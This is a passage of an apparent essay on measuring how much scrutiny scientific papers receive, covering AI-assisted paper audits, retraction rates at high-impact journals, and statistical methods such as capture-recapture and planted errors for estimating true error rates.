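Hardly anyone has measured scrutiny in this sense, so people fall back on things they can count. Citations are the usual choice. (Journal rank is another, which the next section covers.)

Attention sometimes leads people to check a paper. In the summer of 2026, two physicists argued in *Nature* that matter is spread less evenly across the universe than cosmologists had thought. Howlett (2026) reported in *Physicist says splashy new cosmology study made ‘elemental’ mistake* that a preprint arguing they were wrong appeared within about two weeks. Till Sawala, a cosmologist at the University of Helsinki, suspected a mistake as soon as he heard about the paper and thought it important to correct the record.

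By contrast, physicists widely cited a 2006 particle-physics paper and extended it for nearly two decades before a check with Lean, a computer proof checker, exposed a flaw, according to elmerdata.ai's *The Audit Era of Science Begins*. Sawala had a reason to look for a mistake in the cosmology result because it contradicted what most specialists believed. When a result fits their expectations, researchers can cite it for years without having a reason to test it.

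Authors don't always open the works they cite. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026), Zhao, Wang and colleagues examined 111 million references in 2.5 million papers and conservatively estimated that 146,932 references from 2025 point to works that don't exist, which nobody can have read. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* quotes researchers who say that about one in four references in medical articles contains an error. They take this as confirmation that peer reviewers don't routinely check references.

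A paper could have 3,000 citations, nearly all for one sentence in its introduction that later authors copied from each other, and that sentence might have received almost no scrutiny. A paper with 15 citations, all from laboratories that had to get its method working before they could use it, would have received far more.

Downloads are a weaker proxy for scrutiny because a download by a student who reads only the abstract counts the same as one by a careful checker. Publishers' counts can also include automated crawlers. If a lecturer puts a paper on a reading list for 500 students, its downloads jump with little added scrutiny.

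### Comments and critical citations

Someone who criticises a paper has usually examined at least part of it. In April 2026, critics began posting on PubPeer about apparently duplicated images in a 2025 paper on how cancer spreads to bone. The journal issued a correction in June and later an expression of concern, according to Retraction Watch's *Paper touted by MD Anderson gets expression of concern for data ‘concerns’*. The PubPeer thread is good evidence that people compared the images, but it doesn't show that anyone checked the statistics.

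An empty PubPeer page is much harder to interpret. *Decontamination of the scientific literature* (2022) describes a queue of about 1,400 articles that software had flagged as suspicious, each with at least three phrases garbled by paraphrasing software. They were waiting for a volunteer to inspect them and comment. A reader who saw only PubPeer might be unable to tell an article in the queue from one that nobody had doubted.

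Comments and critical citations record only the checks that found a problem. If ten specialists rework a calculation and find no error, they have nothing to post. When Castillo-Ramirez checked papers with AI, journals had nowhere to record the ones that passed. Counting criticism therefore can't show whether an unflagged paper passed a check or was never read. It may still be somewhat useful for comparing fields, since a lack of criticism probably means a little more where critics are active.

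### Reuse, reanalysis and replication

People who build on a dataset or a program have to open the files, which gives them a chance to notice mistakes, but they test only what their own project needs. *AI倒查论文100年！99.2%的顶刊都有问题* (程, 2026), an article for the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI, describes a July 2026 audit in which a US company had AI agents try to reproduce papers from ICML, a leading machine-learning conference. One paper's main selling point was that its method trained only 0.77% of a model's parameters, but the version its authors released had trained 6.31%. Researchers could have used that model for months without noticing the discrepancy, because it would work equally well either way.

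Reanalysis comes closer to what we want to measure, since somebody sets out to test the published numbers, but the word covers checks of very different strength. *No. 034* of the newsletter The Hallway Track (Torres, 2026) reports an audit of 110 articles in economics and political science. The auditors found 85% of them computationally reproducible, which roughly means that the code still produced the published results, but 26 contained substantive coding errors. Even if every article that failed to reproduce was one of the 26, at least nine reproduced despite such errors. Somebody also has to read the code, because rerunning it repeats any mistakes it contains.

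A replication with new data can expose problems that reanalysis will not, such as invented data or a fluke. It fails as a measure of scrutiny when it is too small, like the 100-patient trial that Altman and Bland criticised, or when it shares a fault with the original. For example, another laboratory using the same contaminated chemical as the Canadian physiologists might have confirmed their results.

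### What a direct measure needs

One direct way to measure scrutiny is to describe who checked which claims, what files and tools they had, and how often they find errors of that kind. That description can be meaningless if it omits the files. Carlisle caught very little false data without the patient records, so "an experienced editor checked this trial" could describe either a strong test or almost no test.

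Researchers can measure how often a checker succeeds by planting errors in papers and counting how many it finds, a method examined in a later section. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) did this with 15 astrophysics preprints in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, giving several AI models the same one-sentence request for a referee report. The last column below applies Bayes' rule to their detection rates. It starts from a 20% risk that a paper contains such an error and gives the risk that remains if the model reports none. The calculation ignores false alarms and assumes that real errors are as easy to find as planted ones.

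| Model | Kind of error | Planted errors found | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Mathematics | 73.8% | 6.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | Citations | 22.2% | 16.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Mathematics | 2.4% | 19.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Citations | 4.4% | 19.3% |

When GPT-5.5 checks a paper and reports no errors, the probability that the paper contains a mathematical error falls by more than two-thirds. The same finding from Gemini 3.1 Pro barely changes that probability. An author who received both reports might not be able to tell which model wrote which.

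These rates go out of date quickly. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott (2026), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, tested how well AI systems catch errors in policy research. They found that the first reasoning models, about eighteen months earlier, had caught around 30%. By February 2026 the best models caught about 83%, and in July one caught 99%. If authors say they checked a paper with AI but don't give the model and the date, readers can't tell which of these rates applies.

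### Paying people to look

Malte Elson, a psychologist at the University of Bern, thinks science relies too much on people stumbling across errors. In Nature's *Cash for catching scientific errors*, Elson gives the example of a 2010 economics paper by Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff that helped promote austerity in Europe. Three years passed before Thomas Herndon, a graduate student, exposed mistakes in it.

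Elson co-founded ERROR, a project that copies the "bug bounties" software companies pay to outsiders who find flaws in their code. The University of Bern's *ERROR* page describes the procedure. The project's staff choose a paper, at first in psychology, because it is important or especially worth replicating. If its authors agree, the staff find a suitable investigator to examine the paper and its materials, data and code. The investigator earns a flat fee plus a bonus that rises with the severity of the errors. The staff decide how severe each error is, because the bonus gives investigators a reason to exaggerate. Authors promise to act on the recommendations, and they also receive money if their work proves reliable.

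ERROR publishes an investigator's report even when they find little wrong, so readers can see clean results too. Readers don't have to guess whether someone found a problem and kept quiet, or whether an editor ignored it. The neuroscientists Russell Poldrack and Jan Wessel were the first to try the process. In The Transmitter's *Bounty hunting for blunders*, they discuss why their field should attach less shame to mistakes.

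ERROR has limits as a measure of scrutiny. In *ERЯOR*, Elson, Hussey and colleagues hope to learn how common errors are, but they examine highly cited papers whose authors consented, and authors who know their files are a mess will probably refuse. The project is also small. Its four-year grant of 250,000 Swiss francs would pay for 250 reviews if each cost 1,000 francs and the project had no other expenses. A published report also doesn't show how many errors the investigator missed, though the staff could estimate this by occasionally giving investigators a paper with planted errors.

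### The astrophysics audit

AI makes it possible to check papers on a far larger scale. In November 2026, the physicist and entrepreneur Casey Handmer wrote on X that a project had used the model Claude Opus 5.5 to audit about 50,000 astrophysics papers and had found nearly 1,000 major errors, most of them still uncorrected. *In defense of astrophysics* (2026), by Greg Durrett, a computer scientist who works with astronomers, looks at what the audit involved.

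| Stage | Papers | What the AI looked for |
|---|---|---|
| Indexing | About 150,000 | Nothing |
| Screening | 50,269 | Signs of paper mills, leftover chatbot text, text shared with other papers, retractions, forgotten "TODO" notes |
| Close reading | 659 | Errors in the scientific claims |

The screening found very little wrong. All 872 "major errors" came from the close reading, which covered the 200 most-cited papers and 459 others that the project added later.

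"Audited" could mean either that a paper had been screened or that its science had been examined. Screening might catch a chatbot's reply that an author had pasted in by accident, but it had practically no chance of catching a wrong equation. A paper with a 20% risk of a serious physics error before the screening had about the same risk afterwards. The number of papers whose science was examined was only about 1.3% of the number screened.

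The error rate depends heavily on the denominator. Dividing 872 by 50,269 gives 1.7 errors per 100 papers, and dividing it by 659 gives 132. The first rate is calculated as if tens of thousands of papers had no scientific errors, although nobody looked for any. The second covers mostly highly cited papers, which may not resemble the rest of astrophysics. Both rates also depend on the 872 errors being real.

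Durrett asked Paul Torrey, a computational astrophysicist at the University of Virginia, to review the AI's flags on papers he knew. The first flag was on a 2015 paper by Ma, Hopkins and colleagues about why heavier galaxies contain a larger share of elements heavier than helium. They reported that their simulated galaxies matched real ones. According to the AI, the match depended on mixing calibrations, the formulas astronomers use to convert a galaxy's light into its chemical composition. Torrey thought the paper's wording was perhaps generous but supported by evidence, and not an error. The AI's "correct" version wasn't a full sentence, and it relied too heavily on a single calibration, which astronomers generally avoid because each one is uncertain.

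Torrey co-wrote one of the papers that criticise the 2015 paper's claim, and so had no obvious motive to defend it. "Still uncorrected" is also misleading, because astronomers had noticed the issue and argued about it in later papers. That is a normal way to deal with an overstatement, though it leaves nothing in the correction record.

Durrett's post also discusses the fourth flag, on a 2018 method for simulating how exploding stars push the gas around them. The AI alleged that one adjustment breaks the exact conservation of momentum claimed in the paper. A specialist can check this by adding up the momentum before and after the adjustment, whereas whether a simulation matches observations well enough is partly a matter of judgement. Both count as major errors in the total of 872.

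Durrett concludes that many of the 872 are the AI's mistakes. He may well be right, but a few flags on papers that Torrey happened to know can't show how many. Specialists could estimate the share of real errors to within about ten percentage points by checking 100 flags drawn at random. *To Err Is Human* comes closer to this, because it used a random sample of 2,500 AI papers and had experts review some of the flags. Handmer does not appear to have published a reply to Durrett and Torrey as of early December 2026.

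### A minimum record for "no error found"

Handmer's project could have avoided much of the confusion by publishing a short record for each paper. For "no error found" to carry a number, the record needs at least:

- the version of the paper and the exact claims that someone checked
- the kinds of error they looked for
- the files they had, such as the text alone or the data and code as well
- the name of the checker, or the AI model with its instructions, and the date
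- a result for each claim, with "could not check" kept separate from "no error found"
- the share of planted errors of each kind that this checker finds in similar papers, and how often it flags sound claims

"Could not check" needs its own entry. Four of the papers in the ICML audit depended on AI models that their providers had since withdrawn, so nobody can rerun those experiments. That is a reason for caution, but it isn't evidence that the results were wrong.

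In Proofs and Prompts' *AI reviews are the new normal* (2026), Tim Gehrunger describes a study he and other researchers did for MathArena, a project that tests AI on mathematics. They had the model GPT-6.1 Sol extract the main theorems from arXiv papers and search for explicit counterexamples, then verified each counterexample and classified it by severity. A reader therefore knows which claims the model tested and how. Of 656 papers from January 2025 to July 2026, about 6% had a major error.

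To estimate the risk of serious error in the other 94%, a reader also needs the model's success rate on theorems known to be false. If every major error it reported is real and it finds 90% of seriously wrong papers, about 0.7% of the papers without a reported major error are still seriously wrong. If it finds only half, the figure is 6.3%.

How much a clean result lowers the risk of error also depends on earlier checks. Among 137 papers from August and September 2026, the share with major errors fell to 1.5%, or two papers. Gehrunger thinks the most likely reason is that some authors had already run their drafts through an AI model and fixed what it found, although errors in AI-generated arguments may also be harder for a model to spot. If the first explanation is right, many of the remaining errors are ones that such models miss, and another clean result from a similar model lowers the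 risk very little. A check by a specialist who works through the proof by hand would lower it more, so authors should say which checks they ran before posting.

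## Retraction rates at high-impact journals: more errors or more scrutiny

People who can't measure how much scrutiny a paper has received often use its journal's rank as a proxy. Retraction rates seem to support this, because for years the most prestigious journals retracted a larger share of their papers than other journals did. If that was because more people checked those papers, then a paper in a prestigious journal with no known errors has passed a harder test than most. But if prestigious journals publish more bad work, the paper was more likely to be wrong to begin with.

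### The retraction index

Journals are usually ranked by impact factor, roughly the average number of citations a journal's articles from the previous two years receive in a year. The measure has many known flaws, but Brembs (2018) notes in *Prestigious Science Journals Struggle to Reach Even Average Reliability* that it agrees well with how scientists rank journals by prestige.

In 2011 Ferric Fang and Arturo Casadevall proposed a "retraction index", the number of papers a journal retracts for every 1,000 it publishes. Ten retractions among 20,000 articles, for example, give an index of 0.5. EASE's *Retracted science and retracted index* (2011) summarises their study, which covered 17 journals from 2001 to 2010 with impact factors from 2.00 to 53.484. The index rose strongly with impact factor. Brembs, Button and Munafò fitted a line to the same data in *Deep impact* (2013), and impact factor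 accounted for 77% of the variation in the index.

Seventeen mostly biomedical journals are a very small sample of the more than 30,000 in existence, but larger datasets from the time showed the same pattern. *The Retraction Penalty* (Lu, Jin and colleagues, 2013) reports that retraction rates across the sciences were highest among top journals. *High-profile titles lead the field in number of retractions*, in Times Higher Education, reports the same of data from Thomson Reuters, which then published the impact factor. It also mentions an exception, *Acta Crystallographica Section E*, which had the most retraction notices of any journal between 2006 and 2010 despite an impact factor of 0.41. All 105 came from one large fraud by two researchers at a Chinese university.

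### The correlation in later data

The pattern has since become much less clear. Nagella and Madhugiri calculated the index for three groups of medical journals and compared it with impact factor:

| Group | Journals | Retractions, 2010–2020 | Rank correlation with impact factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anaesthesia | 32 | 334 | 0.14 |
| Neurosurgery | 23 | 57 | 0.31 |
| High-impact clinical journals | 41 | 192 | 0.22 |

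None of the three correlations is statistically significant, but that doesn't show that there is no relationship. With only 23 neurosurgery journals, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.1 to 0.6. The third group also leaves out ordinary journals, so it can't show whether elite journals differ from them. (One entry in that group looks like a mix-up. It gives the journal *Cancer* an impact factor of 292, which belongs to *CA: A Cancer Journal for Clinicians*.)

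The result can also depend on how journals are ranked. Among the high-impact clinical journals, the retraction index did rise with the h-index, another citation measure. But in a machine-learning dataset, Fletcher and Stevenson found a negative correlation between journals' h-indexes and their retraction counts.

A much larger study, *Characteristics of retracted research papers before and during the COVID-19 pandemic* (Furuse, 2024), found that the pattern had reversed. It examined 24.5 million PubMed publications from 1999 to 2022, of which 14,717 had been retracted. Before 2011, retracted papers were more likely than other papers to have appeared in journals with an impact factor above 10. For papers from 2020 to 2022, they were less likely to have done so in 17 of 18 disease categories. These journals published 18.0% of all COVID-19 papers but only 5.6% of the retracted ones. The result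 reversed again under a looser definition of a good journal, the top quarter by a different ranking. Journals in that group published 63.4% of all COVID-19 papers and 75.0% of the retracted ones. Both comparisons are unreliable because only about 40 COVID-19 papers had been retracted.

Furuse thinks the decline at high-impact journals suggests rigorous peer review. Mass retractions elsewhere could produce the same decline. Suppose high-impact journals account for 20 of 100 retractions, and a publisher of low-ranked journals then retracts 300 papers in a clean-up. The high-impact share falls from 20% to 5% without any change at those journals. Hindawi retracted far more than 300 papers in its clean-up, and *The Challenges of Scientific Publishing* reports that one Sage journal retracted nearly 700 in April 2025. Hindawi's overall retraction rate is more than 50 times that of the *New England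 Journal of Medicine*, which retracted 9 of 15,252 papers in Nagella and Madhugiri's data.

Retraction counts are also misleading without the number of papers published. Samuel, Cherian and Thomas (2020), in *Comprehensive Analysis of Retracted Publications in Dentistry*, report that journals with impact factors below four issued 89% of the retractions they studied. But if such journals also publish 89% of dental papers, their retraction rate is average.

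### Two explanations that fit equally well

Like any flag rate, a journal's retraction rate is π·d + (1−π)·q, where the second term comes from false flags. Suppose an elite journal retracts 10 papers in every 10,000 and an ordinary one retracts 1. With no false flags, all of these explanations fit perfectly:

| Explanation | Elite journal | Ordinary journal |
|---|---|---|
| More scrutiny | π = 10%, d = 1% | π = 10%, d = 0.1% |
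| More errors | π = 10%, d = 1% | π = 1%, d = 1% |
| More scrutiny and fewer errors | π = 5%, d = 2% | π = 20%, d = 0.05% |

In the first row, an unflagged paper in the elite journal is as risky as one in the ordinary journal. In the second row it is ten times as risky, and in the third it is a quarter as risky. As with literatures A and B earlier, more data of the same kind can't show which row is correct.

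Editors can also cause a difference in d. High-impact journals are more likely to have clear policies on misconduct, which Daniele Fanelli calls a simple and largely overlooked explanation for their higher retraction rates, in a study quoted in Retraction Watch's *Why Growing Retractions Are (Mostly) a Good Sign* (2013). On this view, readers might find just as many errors in an ordinary journal, but its editors wouldn't know how to handle the complaints.

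Editors do seem to differ a lot in this respect. *The Landscape of problematic papers in the field of non-coding RNA (2025)* compares how many papers each journal had retracted with how many had drawn comments on PubPeer, and finds that many journals had retracted unusually few. The same clear policies can also raise q if editors retract accurate papers over authorship or consent. If an elite journal retracted 5 of every 10,000 papers this way, false flags would account for half of its retraction rate in the example.

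### The case for more scrutiny

Papers in prestigious journals have more readers, and other laboratories are more likely to try to replicate or build on them. Nagella and Madhugiri describe a 2020 case in which *The Lancet* and the *New England Journal of Medicine* each published a COVID-19 paper by the same lead authors, apparently based on entirely fraudulent data. As a result, the World Health Organization temporarily stopped testing the drug hydroxychloroquine in its large international trial. Both journals retracted the papers within weeks. The same fraud in an obscure journal would probably not have stopped a trial, and far fewer people would have had a reason to ask for the data.

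In 2007 Murat Cokol and colleagues put both explanations into a single statistical model, in *How Many Scientific Papers Should Be Retracted?* In simplified form, it works like this:

1. Authors submit manuscripts, some of which are flawed.
2. Journals reject some of the flawed manuscripts and publish the rest. The chance that a flawed manuscript gets through can rise or fall with the journal's impact factor.
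3. Readers scrutinise the published papers. The chance that a flawed paper ends in retraction can also rise or fall with impact factor.
4. The researchers adjust these chances until the model predicts the numbers of retractions that journals at each impact factor actually issued.

The second step sets π for each journal and the third sets d. Cokol and colleagues concluded that high-impact journals receive more scrutiny after publication and contain fewer undetected flawed papers, as in the last row of the table above.

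That conclusion may be right, but retraction counts can't establish it, because a model with weaker screening and less scrutiny at elite journals can predict exactly the same counts. Choosing between the two requires something more, such as an assumption about how strongly screening can vary with rank. A model of this kind also has to assume that all retractions are for flaws and that journals of every rank are equally willing to retract once a flaw comes to light. If Fanelli is right about policies, part of what the model attributes to readers' scrutiny is really a difference in editors' willingness to retract.

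More scrutiny should also lead to faster retractions. Among the 2,047 retracted biomedical papers described earlier, high-impact journals retracted papers significantly sooner, but impact factor explained only about 1% of the variation in the delay. This weak relationship counts slightly against the scrutiny explanation, but it isn't decisive because the delay includes months or years of investigation after someone spots a problem, and the data don't include flawed papers that nobody ever checked.

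### The case for more errors

The neurobiologist Björn Brembs has argued for more than a decade that prestigious journals publish less reliable work. His 2018 review sets retractions aside and collects studies that apply the same measurement to papers from different journals. Extra scrutiny from readers can't affect these results, because the measurements don't depend on readers finding errors.

| Measure | Result at higher-ranked journals |
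|---|---|
| Quality of crystal structures | Below average at five elite journals |
| Effect sizes in 81 psychiatric gene studies | More exaggerated, with smaller samples |
| Statistical power in 650 neuroscience studies | No difference |
| Statistical power in cognitive neuroscience and psychology | Lower |
| Animal studies that report randomisation | Fewer |
| Animal studies that report blinding | No difference |
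| Wrong p-values that change a result's significance | More common |
| Criteria for evidence-based medicine | Better in two studies, no difference in two |
| Duplicated images | Less common |

The crystallography result is one of the stronger ones. Biologists work out a protein's shape from X-ray data and publish a computer model of it, and anyone can check whether the atoms in the model are physically plausible distances apart. Structures in *Cell*, *Molecular Cell*, *Nature*, *Science* and *EMBO Journal* had significantly worse quality scores than average. The score allows for the complexity of the molecule, which addresses the concern that elite journals might publish harder structures.

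Statistical power is the chance that a study detects a real effect. Low power makes a positive result less trustworthy even if the researchers did nothing wrong. In the earlier example, about 45 useless treatments looked effective by chance. If the studies have 80% power, they also detect 80 of the 100 treatments that work, and 36% of the positive results are false. With 20% power, they detect only 20 of the treatments that work, and 69% of the positive results are false.

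A larger study, described in Times Higher Education's *Papers in high-impact journals ‘have more statistical errors’* (2022), supports the same conclusion. It covered just over 50,000 articles in the behavioural and brain sciences. Articles in journals with higher impact factors tended to have weaker statistical evidence, and other researchers were less likely to replicate their findings.

Brembs and colleagues suggest that this happens because scientists' careers depend on publishing in elite journals, which favor new and surprising results. A small study that overestimates an effect looks more surprising than a large one that gets it right. Their example is research linking the gene DRD2 to alcoholism, where early studies reported larger effects and appeared in higher-impact journals than later ones. Some scientists may also be tempted to cheat because the most prestigious journals accept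 fewer than 10% of submissions.

Most of these measures, however, are poor guides to retraction rates. Journals don't retract papers for low power or for failing to mention randomisation, so elite journals could have more of these weaknesses and no more of the fraud or serious error that leads to retraction. Some of the differences may also have innocent explanations. The review reports that gene-name errors are more common at higher-ranked journals, but the researchers who found this suspected that those journals publish longer gene lists, which contain more names for Excel to garble. Brembs's most cautious reading of the evidence is that reliability doesn't depend on the journal at all, in which case a higher π can't explain the old correlation.

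### Brembs's reasons for discounting scrutiny

In the blog post *are more retractions due to more scrutiny*, Brembs (2015) called the scrutiny explanation reasonable but said that the data didn't seem to support it. He was more cautious in the 2013 and 2018 reviews. In 2013, Brembs and colleagues accepted scrutiny as a contributing factor and thought the correlation between journal impact and retractions was probably too strong for unreliable research alone to explain. In 2018, Brembs found no strong case either way but still suspected that the effect of scrutiny was minor.

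One argument against the scrutiny explanation is that most retracted papers come from low-ranking journals, so people must be willing to check papers there and editors must be willing to retract them. This shows only that some errors in low-ranking journals are caught and retracted, which Brembs concedes. Suppose low-ranking journals publish a million papers and retract 1 in 10,000, while elite journals publish 20,000 and retract 10 in 10,000. The low-ranking journals then account for 100 of the 120 retractions, even if an error in an elite journal is ten times as likely to be caught.

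Brembs also argues that if a larger readership led to more retractions, it should lead even more reliably to more citations, since citing a paper is much easier than getting it retracted. Yet journal rank explains only about 20% of the variation in citations and almost 80% of the variation in retractions.

This argument doesn't work, because the retraction percentage is based on the average rates of 17 journals, while the citation percentage is based on individual papers. Citation counts vary enormously within any one journal, and averaging across a journal's papers removes that variation. Suppose half of all papers appear in journals that retract 0.1% of their papers and half in journals that retract 0.01%. The type of journal would explain all of the variation in journals' retraction rates, but only about 0.04% of the variation in whether an individual paper is retracted. Similarly, a journal's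 rank would explain nearly all of the variation in journals' *average* citations, because the impact factor is itself an average of citations.

Brembs's 2018 review has itself been corrected. Brembs wrote that *rejection* rates at the most prestigious journals had fallen below 10%, but meant acceptance rates. *Corrigendum* (Brembs, 2018) fixed this and two other passages without changing any conclusions. If only false conclusions count as errors, the correction wrongly flags the review as erroneous.

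### The same inspection at every rank

Separating the two explanations requires inspecting random papers from journals of every rank in the same way, whether or not anyone has complained about them. The share of papers at each rank with a fault then estimates π for that rank. The inspection should look for the kind of fault that leads to retraction, which rules out most of the measures in Brembs's table.

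*The Prevalence of Inappropriate Image Duplication in Biomedical Research Publications* (Bik, Casadevall and Fang, 2016) is the closest existing test. The three researchers visually inspected 20,621 papers from 40 journals for images that appeared more than once but supposedly showed different experiments. They found such images in 782 papers (3.8%), and at least half of these showed signs of deliberate manipulation. The share of papers with duplicated images ranged from 0.3% at the *Journal of Cell Biology* to 12.4% at the *International Journal of Oncology*. Among papers from 2005 to 2014, this share fell as impact factor rose, and a trend that strong would arise by chance only about 2% of the time.

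Elite journals therefore had fewer papers with this fault. If they also retracted more of their papers for it, the detection probability d must have differed by a larger factor than the retraction rates did. For example, a journal with half the error rate of another and five times the retraction rate would have ten times the detection probability.

Bik and colleagues point out that some journals screen images before publication. The *Journal of Cell Biology* inspects every accepted manuscript for manipulation, which probably explains its 0.3% rate. Screening makes it harder to tell whether elite journals attract more honest authors, but it doesn't weaken the finding that their published papers contain fewer duplicated images. Brembs has a better objection, that elite journals may be good at catching duplicated images but bad at catching everything else. A skilled forger who invents a new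 image for each experiment would pass the inspection, and such forgers may aim for the best journals.

Other image audits don't settle whether errors or scrutiny explain the retraction rates. *Automatic detection of image manipulations in the biomedical literature* used software and found, in a limited sample, that journals with more manipulated images also had more retractions. Both figures are counts, and a journal that publishes more papers will tend to have more of both, so the finding doesn't clearly favour the error explanation. *High prevalence of articles with image-related problems in animal studies* lists rates from separate audits that run from 6.1% at *Molecular and Cellular Biology* to over 25% at *Bioengineered*. Different teams used different methods, so part of that gap may come from how closely they looked.

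The image evidence suggests that the old correlation is more likely to come from greater scrutiny, or greater willingness to retract, than from more errors, because image manipulation is much closer to a typical reason for retraction than low statistical power is. But this evidence covers only one fault in one kind of paper. A similar test of raw data would be more informative because it could catch invented results that look plausible in the published paper.

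Such a test could estimate π directly, but the same sample would probably contain too few retractions to measure d. If 5% of papers are bad and journals retract 1% of the bad ones, inspecting 1,000 papers at each rank would turn up about 50 bad papers, of which most likely none or one would have been retracted. A better estimate of d would divide the retraction rate from the journals' complete records by the π from the sample. Only retractions for the fault in question should count. Otherwise a journal that retracts many plagiarised papers would appear good at catching invented data.

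## Estimating the true rate of error

Inspecting a random sample of papers gives a good estimate of the error rate π only after adjusting for the inspectors' mistakes, because people and programs that check papers miss some errors and flag some sound work. Correction records can't determine π or the detection rate d, since any count of flags fits many combinations of the two. Epidemiologists estimating infections, ecologists counting fish and economists measuring fraud face the same problem, and their methods also work for papers, within limits.

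### Correcting for the checker's mistakes

Suppose a checker examines a random sample of 1,000 papers and flags 60 of them. In 1978 Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published a way to correct such counts for medical screening tests, which also miss cases and raise false alarms. If A is the share of papers that the checker flags, R its recall and F its false-alarm rate, then

A = R·π + F·(1−π)

and solving for π gives

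π = (A − F) / (R − F)

With A at 6% and a recall of 60%, the answer depends heavily on F:

| False-alarm rate F | Estimated error rate π |
|---|---|
| 0% | 10.0% |
| 2% | 6.9% |
| 5% | 1.8% |
| 6% | 0% |

If F is 2%, about 69 of the 1,000 papers are wrong, and the checker flags 41 of them along with 19 sound papers. If F is 5%, only 18 are wrong, and 49 of the 60 flags are false alarms. Recall matters less in this example. Raising it from 60% to 80% with F at 2% lowers the estimate from 6.9% to 5.1%. Sampling chance also affects the estimate. Another 1,000 papers from the same literature could easily produce 45 or 75 flags, which would give estimates of 4.3% or 9.5% with F at 2%.

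Real false-alarm rates can be far higher than 5%. Badalova and Mayr (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, tested five programs that look for fake or faulty references. They used 104 references that they had already checked by hand, 33 of them problematic. Their counts give these rates:

| Program | Recall | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 97% | 51% |
| CheckIfExist | 94% | 48% |
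| Hallucinator | 88% | 39% |
| HalRef | 73% | 75% |
| HalluCiteChecker | 55% | 28% |

If RefChecker flagged 55% of the references in a new set, the formula would give an error rate of 9%. But Badalova and Mayr had only 71 sound references on which to measure false alarms, so RefChecker's actual false-alarm rate could easily be 45% or 57%. The estimate would be 19% at the lower rate and negative at the higher one, which means that false alarms alone could account for all the flags. HalRef flagged a slightly larger share of the sound references than of the bad ones, so its flags are practically useless for estimating the error rate in documents like these.

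Having specialists verify every flag removes most of this problem. F drops to nearly zero, and π is then the share of papers with a confirmed flag divided by the recall. Someone still has to measure the recall, for example by asking the specialists to read some of the unflagged papers.

### Comparing two checkers

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking and releasing them, and seeing how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. This method, capture-recapture, also works for errors if two checkers search the same papers separately. Suppose one checker finds 60 errors and the other finds 50, with 30 in common. The second checker found 30 of the first one's 60, which suggests that it catches about half of all errors. Its 50 errors are then about half of the total:

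N = 60 × 50 / 30 = 100

Between them the checkers found 80 different errors, so about 20 remain that neither noticed. Nobody needs to know either checker's recall in advance.

The estimate is too low if the checkers tend to miss the same things. Suppose the papers contain 200 errors, 100 visible in the text and 100 in raw data that neither checker has. If the checkers independently find 60% and 50% of the visible errors, they will again find about 60 and 50, with 30 in common. The formula still gives 100, and no one could tell from the counts that there are 100 more.

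Errors that differ only in difficulty cause a milder version of this. If both checkers mostly notice the easy ones, the overlap might be 45 instead of 30, and the estimate falls to 67, two more than the 65 they have found. Two AI models with similar training would probably have this problem, as would two referees who trust the same well-known lemma.

Checkers with different specialities cause the opposite mistake, an estimate that is too high. If one reads mainly the proofs and the other mainly the tables, they might share only 10 errors, and the formula would give 300. False alarms also raise the estimate, because two checkers rarely report the same false error.

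### Sudden increases in scrutiny

Tax authorities rarely send two inspectors to the same case, but they have similar cases that received different amounts of scrutiny. Around 1990, the economist Jonathan Feinstein developed a method for such data called detection-controlled estimation. It uses one equation for the chance that someone breaks a rule and another for the chance that an inspector notices, and fits both to the recorded violations at once. Feinstein applied it to US income tax, where some examiners found more evasion than others in comparable returns.

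If tax returns go to examiners at random, and one examiner finds evasion in 6% of returns and another in 3%, the second catches at most half of the evasion. The true rate is at least 6%, but could be much higher if the better examiner also misses a lot. Estimating it requires further assumptions, such as that some feature of taxpayers affects cheating but not detection. Positive-unlabeled methods need the same kind of assumption.

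In *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* (2024), Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales used a sudden change in scrutiny to estimate the rate of corporate fraud. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed in 2002 after the scandal at its client Enron. Andersen's other clients had to find new auditors, and investors and journalists had a reason to look closely at their books. Fraud that had begun before the collapse was therefore more likely to be discovered at these companies than elsewhere.

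Suppose, to use invented numbers, that frauds come to light at 6% of Andersen's former clients and 2% of other companies. If fraud was equally common in both groups and the extra scrutiny exposed every case, then d, the detection probability at other companies, was 2/6, or a third. If the extra scrutiny exposed only half the cases, then 12% of the companies in each group had committed fraud and d was a sixth. The method therefore gives an upper limit on d and a lower limit on π. Dyck and colleagues estimate from the real data that about a third of corporate frauds come to light in normal times, and that about 10% of large US public companies commit securities fraud in any given year.

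Their estimate depends on Andersen's clients having been no more dishonest than other companies, which they argue was the case. Wiley investigated Hindawi's papers because they already looked suspicious, so the results can't be used in the same way to estimate how many of other publishers' papers are bad.

The journal *Anaesthesia* allows a better estimate. The share of trials in which Carlisle found false data rose from 4% to 29% once the journal began routinely requesting patient records. If false data were equally common in both periods, he had been catching at most 4/29, or about 14%, of such trials before the change. This figure is rough because the mix of countries and authors may have changed between the two periods.

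### Planting errors on purpose

Software engineers have long estimated the number of bugs in a program by adding some deliberately and counting how many the testers find. *To Err Is Human*, the audit of 2,500 AI papers by Federico Bianchi and colleagues, applies the idea to research. Its checker looked only for objective mistakes, such as wrong formulas or tables that contradict the text, and a second pass removed likely false alarms. The audit reported an average of 4.66 mistakes per paper across two leading conferences and a journal.

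The 263 confirmed mistakes out of 316 reviewed give a precision of 83%. To measure recall, the researchers planted 90 errors in copies of five papers that members of the team had co-written, and ran the checker three times on each copy. It found 60% of the planted errors on average. Combining these numbers gives the true number of mistakes per paper:

4.66 × 0.832 / 0.60 = 6.5

Both corrections are uncertain. The precision figure comes from 60 papers in which the checker had reported at least one potentially serious mistake, so it may not hold for other papers. The people who judged the reports had also built the checker. Planted errors are probably easier to find than real ones, because the authors and reviewers had already missed the real ones. If the checker's recall for real errors is only 40%, the average paper has 9.7 errors.

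Most of these mistakes are minor, though one in a 2020 paper on optimal control invalidated three of its four main theoretical results. The checker reported at least one potentially substantive mistake in 24% to 36% of papers, depending on the venue. That share is harder to adjust, because people disagree about what is substantive. Among the 263 confirmed mistakes, the checker put 76 in that category and the human reviewers put 86, but they agreed on only 62.

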